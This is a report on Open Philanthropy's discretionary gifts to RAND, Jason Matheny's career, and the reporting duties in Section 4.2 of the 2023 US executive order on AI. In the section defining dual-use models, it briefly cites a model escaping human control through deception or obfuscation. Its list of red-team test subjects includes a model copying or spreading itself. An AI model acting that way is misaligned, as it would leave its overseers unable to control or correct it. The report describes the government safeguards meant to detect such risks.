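# Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND and RAND's part in the 2023 US executive order on AI

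## What are RAND and Open Philanthropy, and how did Jason Matheny come to link them?

RAND is a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that has advised the US government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco foundation that gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 the foundation gave RAND millions of dollars for work on artificial intelligence and other emerging technology, to spend at the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. That year RAND researchers also helped the White House officials writing President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics argue that the money gave influence over federal policy to a donor with strong views on the dangers of AI. RAND says its researchers were answering officials' requests for technical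 help.

Biden signed the order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. Its premise was that "harnessing AI for good and realizing its myriad benefits requires mitigating its substantial risks", and the risks it listed ranged from fraud, bias and lost jobs to threats to national security. Much of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about large AI models and computing clusters. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry. *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, a 2025 Fox News article about Matheny, reported that many people in the industry saw the order as overreach. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

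### RAND and its government clients

RAND began as a way to keep wartime scientists working on military problems after World War II. The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND (short for "research and development") under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates the project's start to December 1945, while RAND's *Our History* dates it to 1946. The first assignment, due in three weeks, was to design a "world-circling spaceship", or satellite.

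In 1948 the project left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, the Ford Foundation made this possible by giving RAND an interest-free loan and guaranteeing a bank loan, which together provided $1 million in operating capital. Ford enlarged its loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research. Private philanthropy has therefore supported RAND since it became independent, originally to reduce its dependence on a single government client.

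During the Cold War, RAND's analysts worked out how American bombers could survive a surprise Soviet attack and strike back, an idea at the core of nuclear deterrence. RAND's Paul Baran wanted a communications network that would keep working after a nuclear blast. He proposed breaking messages into pieces that could travel by different routes, which is how the internet moves data. RAND also did early work on AI. By its own count, six of the 20 chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, were earlier RAND reports. From the 1960s, RAND also studied social policy. One experiment enrolled 2,750 families in different health insurance plans to measure the effect of making patients share the cost.

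RAND still gets most of its money from the federal government. It took in $469.7 million in its 2025 fiscal year, net of subcontracts and of research it initiated itself, and about 71% of that came from federal agencies, according to the categories in RAND's *How We're Funded*. Foundations and charitable contributions supplied nearly a fifth. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give a higher federal share, 92%, but that figure covers only US contracts and grants, not gifts. The same statements show that contributions, which include unconditional promises of future money, grew from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025.

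RAND's standing in government comes mainly from its four federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). One works for the Air Force, one for the Army, one for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and related military bodies, and one for the Department of Homeland Security. An FFRDC is a private organisation, or a unit within one, that an agency retains long term to do work that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do as well.

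The arrangement runs in cycles of up to five years. The agency and the parent organisation first sign a sponsoring agreement that defines the centre's mission and the outside work it may accept. The agency then awards the centre a contract without competition. Before renewing, the agency must review whether it still needs the centre and how well the centre has performed. *Federal Research* (2019), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Pentagon spent roughly $400 million a year on its five centres for studies and analysis, three of which were run by RAND.

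Centre staff can see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data that ordinary contractors cannot. In return, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's section on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires a centre to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence", to be free from organisational conflicts of interest and to disclose its affairs fully to the sponsoring agency. GAO defines an organisational conflict as a situation in which other interests or relationships leave a body unable, or potentially unable, to give the government impartial advice. Personal conflicts can arise from shares, gifts, consulting work or other research funding. The Pentagon's rules on personal conflicts cover chief executives as well as analysts, if they are in a position to shape findings.

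RAND told the auditors that it checks staff for conflicts project by project, because staff do not know at the start of a year what they will work on. The federal rules govern the centres but not everything else RAND does, and the disclosures they require go to the sponsoring agency rather than the public. The auditors also found that the Pentagon did not track whether it had acted on the centres' recommendations, although RAND's Air Force centre had begun keeping its own record in 2015. It is hard to trace how advice affects policy, even when the advice is a formal study done under contract.

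RAND's *Research Integrity* commits it to disclose who paid for published research and to make its staff declare conflicts of interest. Elsewhere RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies and that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview with Schneider for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Matheny said of sponsors, "they own the question. We own the results." He added that about a third of the time, RAND persuades a sponsor to ask a better question.

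That formula protects findings from the people who pay for them. It protects the agenda much less, since whoever sets the research question decides what gets studied. A discretionary gift fits the formula badly, because the sponsor poses no question and the chief executive chooses the questions himself. This can be read as giving RAND more independence, or as a donor backing a person whose choices it has good reason to expect it will like. On the second reading, it matters a good deal who the donor and the chief executive are.

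### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy started as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy served as that staff. The communications director of Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, describes its people as "outsourced staff" for the couple's foundation in an account of the name change. Between 2014 and the renaming, it directed more than $4 billion, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

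Moskovitz has had a financial interest in AI as well as a charitable one. He was a major investor in the AI developer Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

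The foundation's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. 80,000 Hours (2018), the movement's careers organisation, called Holden Karnofsky, who founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, one of the most influential figures in the movement's development. Part of the movement concentrates on cheap health measures in poor countries and on the treatment of farm animals. Another part, called longtermism, gives great weight to people not yet born, and so to preventing disasters that could cut the human future short, chiefly engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI.

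People disagree sharply about this second strand. One defender told Roytburg (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that it is only the view that an unprepared world should do more to prevent such risks, and laughed off the charge that the movement resembles a cult. Fox News quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official who described a "doomsayer philosophy" whose followers want to restrict the technology's growth.

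Open Philanthropy explained why it funds work on AI policy in an essay published on the day it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money would help). It thinks AI does well on these tests because competition quickly rewards the company that pushes a technology forward, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne mostly by other people. It therefore expects companies to spend too little on safety, and regards safety and governance as "classic cases for philanthropic investment". It has funded such work since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

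The essay acknowledges that nobody can measure the chance of a global catastrophe the way researchers can measure lead in people's blood to judge a grant meant to reduce lead poisoning. In such areas the foundation relies on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons between grants, so a great deal depends on its judgement of people and institutions. Karnofsky's theory of giving also supports this approach. He thinks governments can pay only for reasonably safe bets, so philanthropists should hire the best researchers, think long-term and accept that most of their projects will fail.

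People at the foundation also cared about who worked in government. In 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, said he "would love to see more people getting jobs in the US government" relevant to AI and to the movement's other causes. Matheny had made much the same appeal while working in the government a few months earlier.

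### Matheny's path into government

Matheny grew up in Louisville, Kentucky, and went to college in Chicago planning to become an architect. In the library there, he came across a World Bank report on health in poor countries. He recalled in RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) that one number in the report, about 2.5 million deaths a year from vaccine-preventable diseases, helped turn him towards public health. He was working on HIV prevention in India in 2002 when scientists announced that they had built the polio virus from scratch. A polio vaccine already existed, but he worried that somebody would use the same method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza, or to make something worse than either.

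Matheny began reading about biotechnology and risk, and wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessment. Marshall wrote back and invited him to Washington. Matheny also worked on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the introduction to his 2016 talk at a conference for effective altruists.

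He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays outside scientists to work on problems for the US intelligence agencies. *Superforecasters, Software, and Spies* (2017), a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, describes IARPA's projects as high-risk and high-payoff. Matheny oversaw one of the best known, in which tens of thousands of ordinary people tried to predict world events. He directed the agency from 2015 to 2018, according to Statecraft (2023), an interview series on how government works.

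### The 2017 talk

While running IARPA, Matheny spoke to effective altruists, many of them young, about working in government. Critics have quoted the talk against him ever since. In the full transcript (Matheny 2017), his argument is more specific than the quotations suggest, and much of it is arithmetic.

Matheny had not thought himself an especially good researcher on emerging risks, and believed that others, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, were better. But in government he could steer money to them. More generally, he argued that quite junior people in the White House budget office and on the congressional committees that approve spending have a say in decisions worth billions. He reasoned that a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation.

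Research agencies offer the same leverage. Their programme managers are typically in their thirties, stay no more than about five years and control tens of millions of dollars. One IARPA biologist had more than $50 million to develop ways for suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. That was more than Matheny could have expected to earn in his lifetime, a pointed comparison for this audience, since some effective altruists aim to earn as much as they can in order to give it away. Matheny argued that even if bureaucracy meant an agency's money did only a tenth as much good as money spent outside government, the sums were so large that directing them would still be worthwhile.

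Matheny's second argument was that only governments can make some decisions, such as whether to go to war and which weapons to field. He wanted to "engage more effective altruists within these positions where they can influence those decisions". He said people could also have influence from outside government, since most of those who worked at IARPA were contractors and think tanks sometimes deeply shaped an administration's thinking. He mentioned the Heritage Foundation's influence on the Trump administration of the time and named four other institutions, but not RAND. He advised his listeners to move between government, industry, universities and nonprofits during their careers because, he said, officials who have only ever been officials never learn how other places work. He also asked them to get in touch, because he had trouble filling posts.

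Matheny said little about AI in the talk. He named it as one subject of risk research, giving accidents and autonomous weapons as examples, and mentioned IARPA's part in leading the White House strategy on AI research. He gave separate lists of agencies to join for global health and animal welfare. He did not propose regulating AI companies or making them report to the government.

The quotations in Fox News mostly match the transcript, which the movement published in full on its website, but they give little context. The article quotes Matheny as saying that "fairly junior positions" can "wield incredible influence". The lightly edited transcript has "have" instead of "wield", and the passage is about people who work on budgets. The article also repeats the former Defense Department official's claim that Matheny called on his listeners to "explicitly infiltrate" think tanks and government.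 The word "infiltrate" does not appear in the transcript, and Matheny never recommends in the talk that people hide their views or affiliations.

The critics do have a point, though. Matheny was a senior official addressing the members of a movement as "we", and he wanted more of them in government because of the influence they would have there. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that his interest lies in "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service". That fairly describes half the talk, but it leaves out which young people he was speaking to and why he thought they in particular should go into government.

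### From Georgetown to RAND

After IARPA, Matheny followed his own advice and changed sectors. He became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and other new technologies. This was the first large-scale link between his career and Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding, the Washington Examiner reported. When Schneider later remarked that the foundation had given Matheny a lot of latitude in CSET's early years, Matheny did not dispute it and compared the unconstrained money at CSET with what he had at RAND.

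Matheny served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He held three overlapping titles: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He brought in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, to work on AI policy. Matheny left more than a year before Biden signed the order.

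On 7 June 2022 RAND (2022) announced that Matheny would become its sixth president and chief executive on 5 July, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011. The search committee had considered nearly 200 people. Michael Leiter, RAND's board chair, said the board had asked staff, clients, grantmakers and donors what kind of leader RAND needed. He did not name the donors, and his statement is not evidence that Open Philanthropy was among them. In any case, Matheny's record gave the board ample reason to choose him. He had run a federal research agency and a think tank, Congress had appointed him to a national commission on AI in 2018, and he had read RAND's work for years as a customer. In 2023, while running RAND, he also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

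In August 2022, a month into the job, Matheny told writers for RAND's own magazine that his priorities were to make democracies more competitive, to prevent technological disaster, and to halt what RAND calls "Truth Decay", the shrinking role of facts in public life. He explained the second with an example from biology rather than AI. Making a virus from scratch costs about $100,000, he said, and developing a vaccine costs more than $1 billion, so the attacker has an advantage of 10,000 to one. He also wanted RAND to understand China as deeply as it had once understood the Soviet Union, and to study Americans whom the economy had left behind.

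Asked how he would like future histories to remember him, Matheny said for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". The figure is probably half a joke, but the answer is a good guide to how he thinks. Across the roughly eight billion people now alive, that reduction would save slightly less than one life in expectation. It is a grand ambition only if one also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent, as longtermists do. Three years later, RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approaches the subject. Both statements can be true, since an institution of 2,000 people need not share its chief executive's views, but Matheny's own concern with extinction was on record from his first summer in the job.

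Matheny had worried about catastrophic risks from technology for two decades, and had said publicly that preventing them was a priority for RAND, before Open Philanthropy's 2023 gifts arrived, so it is hard to claim that the gifts gave him those concerns. They could, however, change how much he was able to do about them at RAND, where most of the money is for studying questions that someone else has chosen.

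He was open about wanting that freedom. Just after his first year in the job, he told Schneider that RAND had as much unconstrained money as early RAND or CSET, perhaps more, though it made up a smaller share of the budget. He said the money came from foundations and from some unusually ambitious government projects, such as those for Marshall's old office at the Pentagon. He quoted the Washington saying that "personnel is policy", and mentioned that interviewers for some long-term research posts ask candidates about compassion towards future generations. He also advertised a new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, whose fellows would choose how to spend about 80% of their time and use the rest for analysis for working policymakers.

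## How much did Open Philanthropy give RAND, and on what terms?

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND, totaling $32 million, for work on AI and other emerging technology. It gave another $14 million for biosecurity (protection against natural and engineered pandemics). RAND could spend all of this money at Matheny's discretion. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplied most or all of the money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

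| Award date | Amount | What Matheny allocated it to | Who recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5m | A technology policy training programme; a research fund on emerging technology and security | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5m | The training programme; the Pardee RAND Graduate School; a new China research centre; the research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| No published date; online by May 2024 | $14m | Biosecurity research and training | Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
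| April 2024 | $2.5m | The training programme; the research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5m | Several initiatives | Not named in the foundation's grant listing |
| August 2024 | $6m | RAND's technology and security policy centre | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5m | The same four uses as in October 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser |
| **Total** | **$46m** | **$32m for AI and emerging technology, $14m for biosecurity** | |

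Muehlhauser led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, Levin worked on its AI governance and policy team, and Snyder-Beattie led its biosecurity work. The reasons they published for the gifts were mostly about Matheny. When Open Philanthropy announced the first gift, it wrote that it was impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and that RAND was well placed to use the money. It repeated these reasons almost word for word a year later. It did not describe a research plan either time.

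The latest gift with a published amount is the one in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. There may have been others. RAND thanks the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages charitable accounts for donors, for an unrestricted gift "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", Open Philanthropy's new name. RAND says only that the gift was at least $100,000 and came in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It could be the May gift, paid through the trust, or a separate one.

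### What "discretionary" means

Open Philanthropy had paid RAND for a conventional study nearly a decade earlier. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring a report on the consequences of legalising marijuana, but set aside no money for it. RAND asked for help, and Good Ventures paid $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. Beau Kilmer, the RAND drug policy researcher who would lead the work, thought it would cost at least $123,000, and the state had found the other $20,000. The money was for a specific report, for which the law set a deadline and some of the questions, such as what regulating marijuana would cost or save the state.

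The foundation also wrote that Vermont might never legalise the drug, that a cheaper researcher might do nearly as well, and that RAND's rates seemed "fairly high". After the report came out, foundation staff talked to Kilmer about it and read some of the press coverage.

The later gifts had almost none of this structure. Open Philanthropy explained a $10.5 million grant in about a hundred words, after using more than a thousand for one of $103,000. Its descriptions of the 2023 gifts contain no research question, named author, deadline or list of reports due. Matheny decided how to use the money, and RAND would choose the studies. The descriptions also give Open Philanthropy no right to see drafts or approve findings, which leaves RAND to review the work. A full gift agreement could contain conditions that a short public summary leaves out, but the tax filings show none. Grantable's *The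 Rand Corporation*, a compilation of funders' tax returns, lists nine payments to RAND from Good Ventures, all labelled "general support".

RAND's accounts leave open whether "discretionary" meant free of every condition. RAND classes a gift as free of donor restrictions when the donor attaches no stipulations, even if RAND's own managers then earmark the money. Matheny's decision to put part of a gift into a China centre would therefore not make it a restricted gift. Yet RAND recorded only $3.8 million of unrestricted contributions in the fiscal year from October 2023 to September 2024. By its own dates, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $24 million in discretionary gifts for AI and emerging technology during those twelve months, so RAND must have booked most of that money in other years or as restricted. If RAND booked it as restricted, the reason may simply be timing, since RAND also treats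 a promise of future payment as restricted until the money is due.

Tax law also limited what the donor could ask for, because a private foundation faces a penalty tax if it pays for lobbying on legislation. In its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation answered "no" to the question of whether it had paid anything to influence legislation. That answer has little bearing on the executive order, because the lobbying rules do not count executive branch action as legislation.

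In practice, Open Philanthropy had most control when it decided whether to give again. It gave in several instalments over about two years, so it could see what Matheny had done with one gift before making the next. It also knew roughly where the money was going, since its announcements listed the uses. The August 2024 gift was close to an ordinary earmarked grant. Open Philanthropy described it as discretionary, but Matheny had put all $6 million into the technology and security policy centre, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* names the centre in its title. The choice was formally Matheny's, but whether he and the foundation had agreed on it beforehand is not on record.

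### Why the totals for 2023 differ

In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, put the 2023 total at $16 million. He cited the foundation's pages for the April and October gifts, which were $5.5 million and $10.5 million. He described the money as meant to advance "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That phrase is the foundation's name for a category of its grants. Matheny chose wider uses, including the graduate school and research on China. Cruz's total did not include another $13.5 million for AI and emerging technology that the foundation had announced by the time he wrote.

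The other figure comes from Politico, whose December 2023 article first drew wide attention to RAND's part in the order. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relayed Politico's number as "more than $15 million this year". This could be a cautious rounding of the same $16 million, but the tax data suggest another possibility. For 2023, Grantable lists payments from Good Ventures of $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and $666,667. The $10 million payment matches neither AI gift and is probably most of the biosecurity money. Added to the $5.5 million April gift, it makes $15.5 million. Politico would have reached that total if it counted AI and biosecurity together and the October gift was not yet on the foundation's website.

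The date of the biosecurity gift is the least certain. Open Philanthropy said the gift was for policy research, technical research and training people for the field, but did not say when it was made. The money was to be spent at Matheny's discretion as RAND's president, so the gift cannot predate July 2022, when he took the job. The payments Grantable records from Good Ventures begin in 2023, and the foundation's website showed the full $14 million by May 2024. The most likely explanation is that Good Ventures paid $10 million in 2023 and added to it later, although the smaller payments in the tax data do not add up exactly to the remaining $4 million.

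Including biosecurity raises the 2023 total from $16 million to $26 million if only the $10 million payment is counted, or to $30 million if the whole gift is counted. It is reasonable to include it when asking how much the foundation was giving Matheny to spend on the dangers of new technology, and the order did deal with the use of AI to make biological weapons. For money given specifically for AI and emerging technology, $16 million is the right figure.

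### Did the October gift come before the order?

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the $10.5 million gift only to "October 2023", as does Good Ventures' entry of the same name. Judging by the calendar alone, the gift probably came before the signing, since only the last two days of October fall on or after it.

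The tax records point to a date several months earlier. Good Ventures' financial year runs from July to June, so payments made in April and October 2023 should appear in different annual returns, but Grantable lists both under the same year. A second compilation, GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, lists the $10.5 million alongside total assets of $5.86 billion, the figure the foundation reported for the year ending 30 June 2023. If the compilers have matched the grant to the right return, Good Ventures had paid the money, or at least approved it, by then, four months before Biden signed the order.

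RAND's figures fit that account. It reported that its unrestricted contributions rose from $0.4 million to $32.4 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2023. The next year's total, $3.8 million, is too small to include an unrestricted gift of $10.5 million received that October. In the summer of 2023, Matheny was already comparing his unconstrained money with what he had had at CSET. That would be odd if he had only $5.5 million from the foundation, though he had other sources too.

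None of this is conclusive. The compilers copy data in bulk and make mistakes (GrantExec places RAND in Palo Alto), and one of them could have paired one year's assets with another year's grants. RAND may also have classed the October gift as restricted, as it seems to have done with some of the 2024 money. Still, the gift very probably came before the order, and RAND may have known about it for much of the time officials were drafting the order.

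### What the money built

The first gift launched the training programme and the research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the gift's purpose as fellowships and research, so the training programme is almost certainly the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship that Matheny was advertising that summer. The research fund had a much looser purpose, which was to produce information that policymakers need "to make wise decisions about emerging technology and security priorities". That could cover nearly anything Matheny thought important.

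A RAND researcher normally needs a client before starting work, but a fund like this lets them start without one. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that are too big, too complex or too new for its clients. Donated money also lets researchers respond quickly when an official asks for help, without first negotiating a contract.

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy added the graduate school and the China centre to the list. The school, which trains policy analysts inside RAND, was growing in these years. RAND (2024) reported that scholarship donations rose by 83% during a fundraising campaign from March 2020 to November 2024, and that the school opened a campus near Washington and started a master's degree in national security policy. The school is now called the RAND School of Public Policy, and RAND now lists a master's in technology policy as well. Open Philanthropy was one of several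 donors behind this growth, and neither it nor RAND has published how much of each gift went to the school. The China centre fits a priority Matheny had set in 2022, before any of these gifts.

The same campaign raised $466 million, the most in RAND's history, and led to a new research division, Global and Emerging Risks, and 18 new centres, institutes and chairs. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $43.5 million by then, about 9% of the campaign total if RAND counted all of it. But the announcement's list of notable contributions does not include Open Philanthropy.

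The technology and security policy centre, now called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, is the part of RAND most closely tied to this money. Besides research, it develops and critiques specific legal and policy options and offers what RAND calls "timely analysis for decision-makers". Only the $6 million gift of August 2024 went to the centre by name. The earlier gifts may have paid for much of its work through the fellowship and the research fund, but their descriptions do not mention it.

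### Other donors to RAND's AI work

The largest other source of money with a published figure is the Audacious Project, a collaborative that raises large sums for a few projects at a time. In 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which would leave around $21 million for RAND if the two split the whole sum. The aim was that by 2027 any new AI system could be rigorously tested for safety before release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). One contributor, the High Tide Foundation, reported paying RAND $333,334 for the project.

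RAND's donor list for its 2025 fiscal year includes several others with an interest in AI risk or effective altruism. Among them are Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on the dangers of AI; Longview; and Effektiv Spenden, a German group that directs donations to charities it judges highly effective. Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs promise part of their wealth to charity, gave RAND $1 million in 2024, according to Grantable. These donors may not all have funded the centre, because RAND's list does not match donors to projects, and the centre's own page says only that donors support much of its research. The published sums also date from 2024 or later, so they are of little use for working out who was paying for RAND's AI policy work while the White House was writing the order.

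### How large were the gifts beside RAND's budget?

The gifts were small compared with RAND's total revenue. RAND took in $501.7 million in fiscal year 2023, $510.7 million in 2024 and $555.7 million in 2025, according to its audited accounts. (The $469.7 million on its funding page is a net figure for 2025.) The $32 million for AI and emerging technology equals about 2% of the three-year total, and the full $46 million about 3%. Gifts of this size could not have given a donor control of RAND, and RAND would have survived easily without them.

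But most of RAND's income pays for work that clients have ordered. Contributions, which include gifts like these, came to about $204 million over the same three years, and the $46 million equals nearly a quarter of that. Contributions rose most sharply at the start, from $14.8 million in the 2022 fiscal year to $74.6 million in 2023, the first full year under Matheny. If, by the end of September, Good Ventures had made all the payments that Grantable lists for 2023, it supplied more than a third of that $74.6 million.

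Grantable greatly overstates Good Ventures' share of giving to RAND. It attributes $39.3 million of the $50 million it records for RAND between 2020 and 2024 to Good Ventures, or nearly 80%. But the top 25 funders in its table do not include the Gates Foundation, Arnold Ventures or the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, all of which RAND thanked for notable gifts during its campaign.

Open Philanthropy's gifts were probably a much larger share of the centre's budget than of RAND's as a whole, but RAND's accounts do not show the centre's budget separately. RAND spent about $465 million in its 2024 fiscal year and has around 2,000 staff, which works out at roughly $230,000 per person, including overheads. At that rate, the August 2024 gift would pay for about 26 people for a year, and all six AI and technology gifts would pay for nearly 140. Even a fraction of that money would be a large part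 of a new research centre's budget.

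## What did the order make AI developers report, and how long did the duty last?

The dispute over RAND's part in the executive order is mostly about Section 4.2, a few pages in a document of nearly 20,000 words. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 tasks that the order gave to federal agencies. The order was the third-longest in American history, behind two that set out the military's manual for courts martial. Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, was testifying against the order in Congress, but he accepted that presidents may tell agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI. He objected mainly to Section 4.2, which put duties directly on private companies.

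The order required AI companies to report information, but they did not need a licence to train a model or approval to release one. It also set no safety standard that a model had to meet. The reporting began in January 2024 and lasted just under a year.

### Which models counted

The order, published as the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied the duty to companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. A dual-use foundation model is one that:

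- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without people labelling it first);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts; and
- performs very well, or could with easy changes perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

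The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws in many targets. Or it might escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Security officials had worried about weapons and hacking long before ChatGPT. The last example is closer to what worries Open Philanthropy and other longtermist funders about advanced AI.

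A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. A company therefore could not avoid the reporting duty by training its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents.

The definition would have been hard to apply by itself because it depends on what a model can do. A developer may not know that until after training, but the duty covered planned training too. The order therefore also used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a company can estimate before training starts.

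### What companies had to report

A company had to tell the government about any training it was doing or planning, and about the physical and digital security protecting that training from tampering. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them. The weights are the parameters a finished model runs on, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

The company also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

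- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and
- whether it could copy or spread itself.

They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the test results.

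Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quoted, read the section as forcing companies to run tests as well as report the results. The interim wording did not require tests. It covered testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to report. The permanent wording was more ambiguous, because it required results from "relevant" tests based on NIST's guidance, and officials could have read that as requiring companies to run those tests.

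The order separately required any organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. These reports would show the government who could train a very large model, whether or not they had announced a plan to do so.

### The thresholds

The order told the Commerce Secretary to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to update the criteria regularly. Until then, three interim thresholds applied:

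| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a general model.

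Training runs never reach the theoretical maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If the cluster averaged 40% of its peak, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30%, it would take nearly 39 days. The smallest cluster that had to be reported could therefore train the smallest model that had to be reported in roughly a month.

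In 2023 such a cluster was enormous. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the speed of an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about 50,000 chips to reach the threshold. But that appears to be the chip's speed with sparsity, a technique that doubles the quoted speed by skipping some calculations. Without sparsity, the cluster would need about 100,000 chips.

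A company had to report a model that crossed the training-compute threshold even if the cluster it used was too small to report. With 25,000 H100s, a quarter of the cluster threshold, reaching the compute threshold would have taken about four months at 40% of peak performance. The owner of a cluster above the cluster threshold had to report it even if nobody had used it to train anything.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, so many more organisations could reach it, including well-funded university laboratories. Training on about 100 H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach it in a month.

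Compute is a practical trigger for reporting because developers can measure it and only a few could afford 10^26 operations. But it is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained for a narrow purpose can be more hazardous than a large general one, as the lower biological threshold reflected, and better training methods let developers achieve the same abilities with fewer operations. Omaar (2024) questioned computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. The order dealt with the problem only by requiring the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date.

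### Foreign cloud customers and DNA orders

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies report any foreign customer using their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The interim test for such a model was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the size threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report such customers too, and verify the identity of everyone who opened an account.

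Unlike the duties on developers, these rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015. Commerce had proposed a rule on foreign training runs by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

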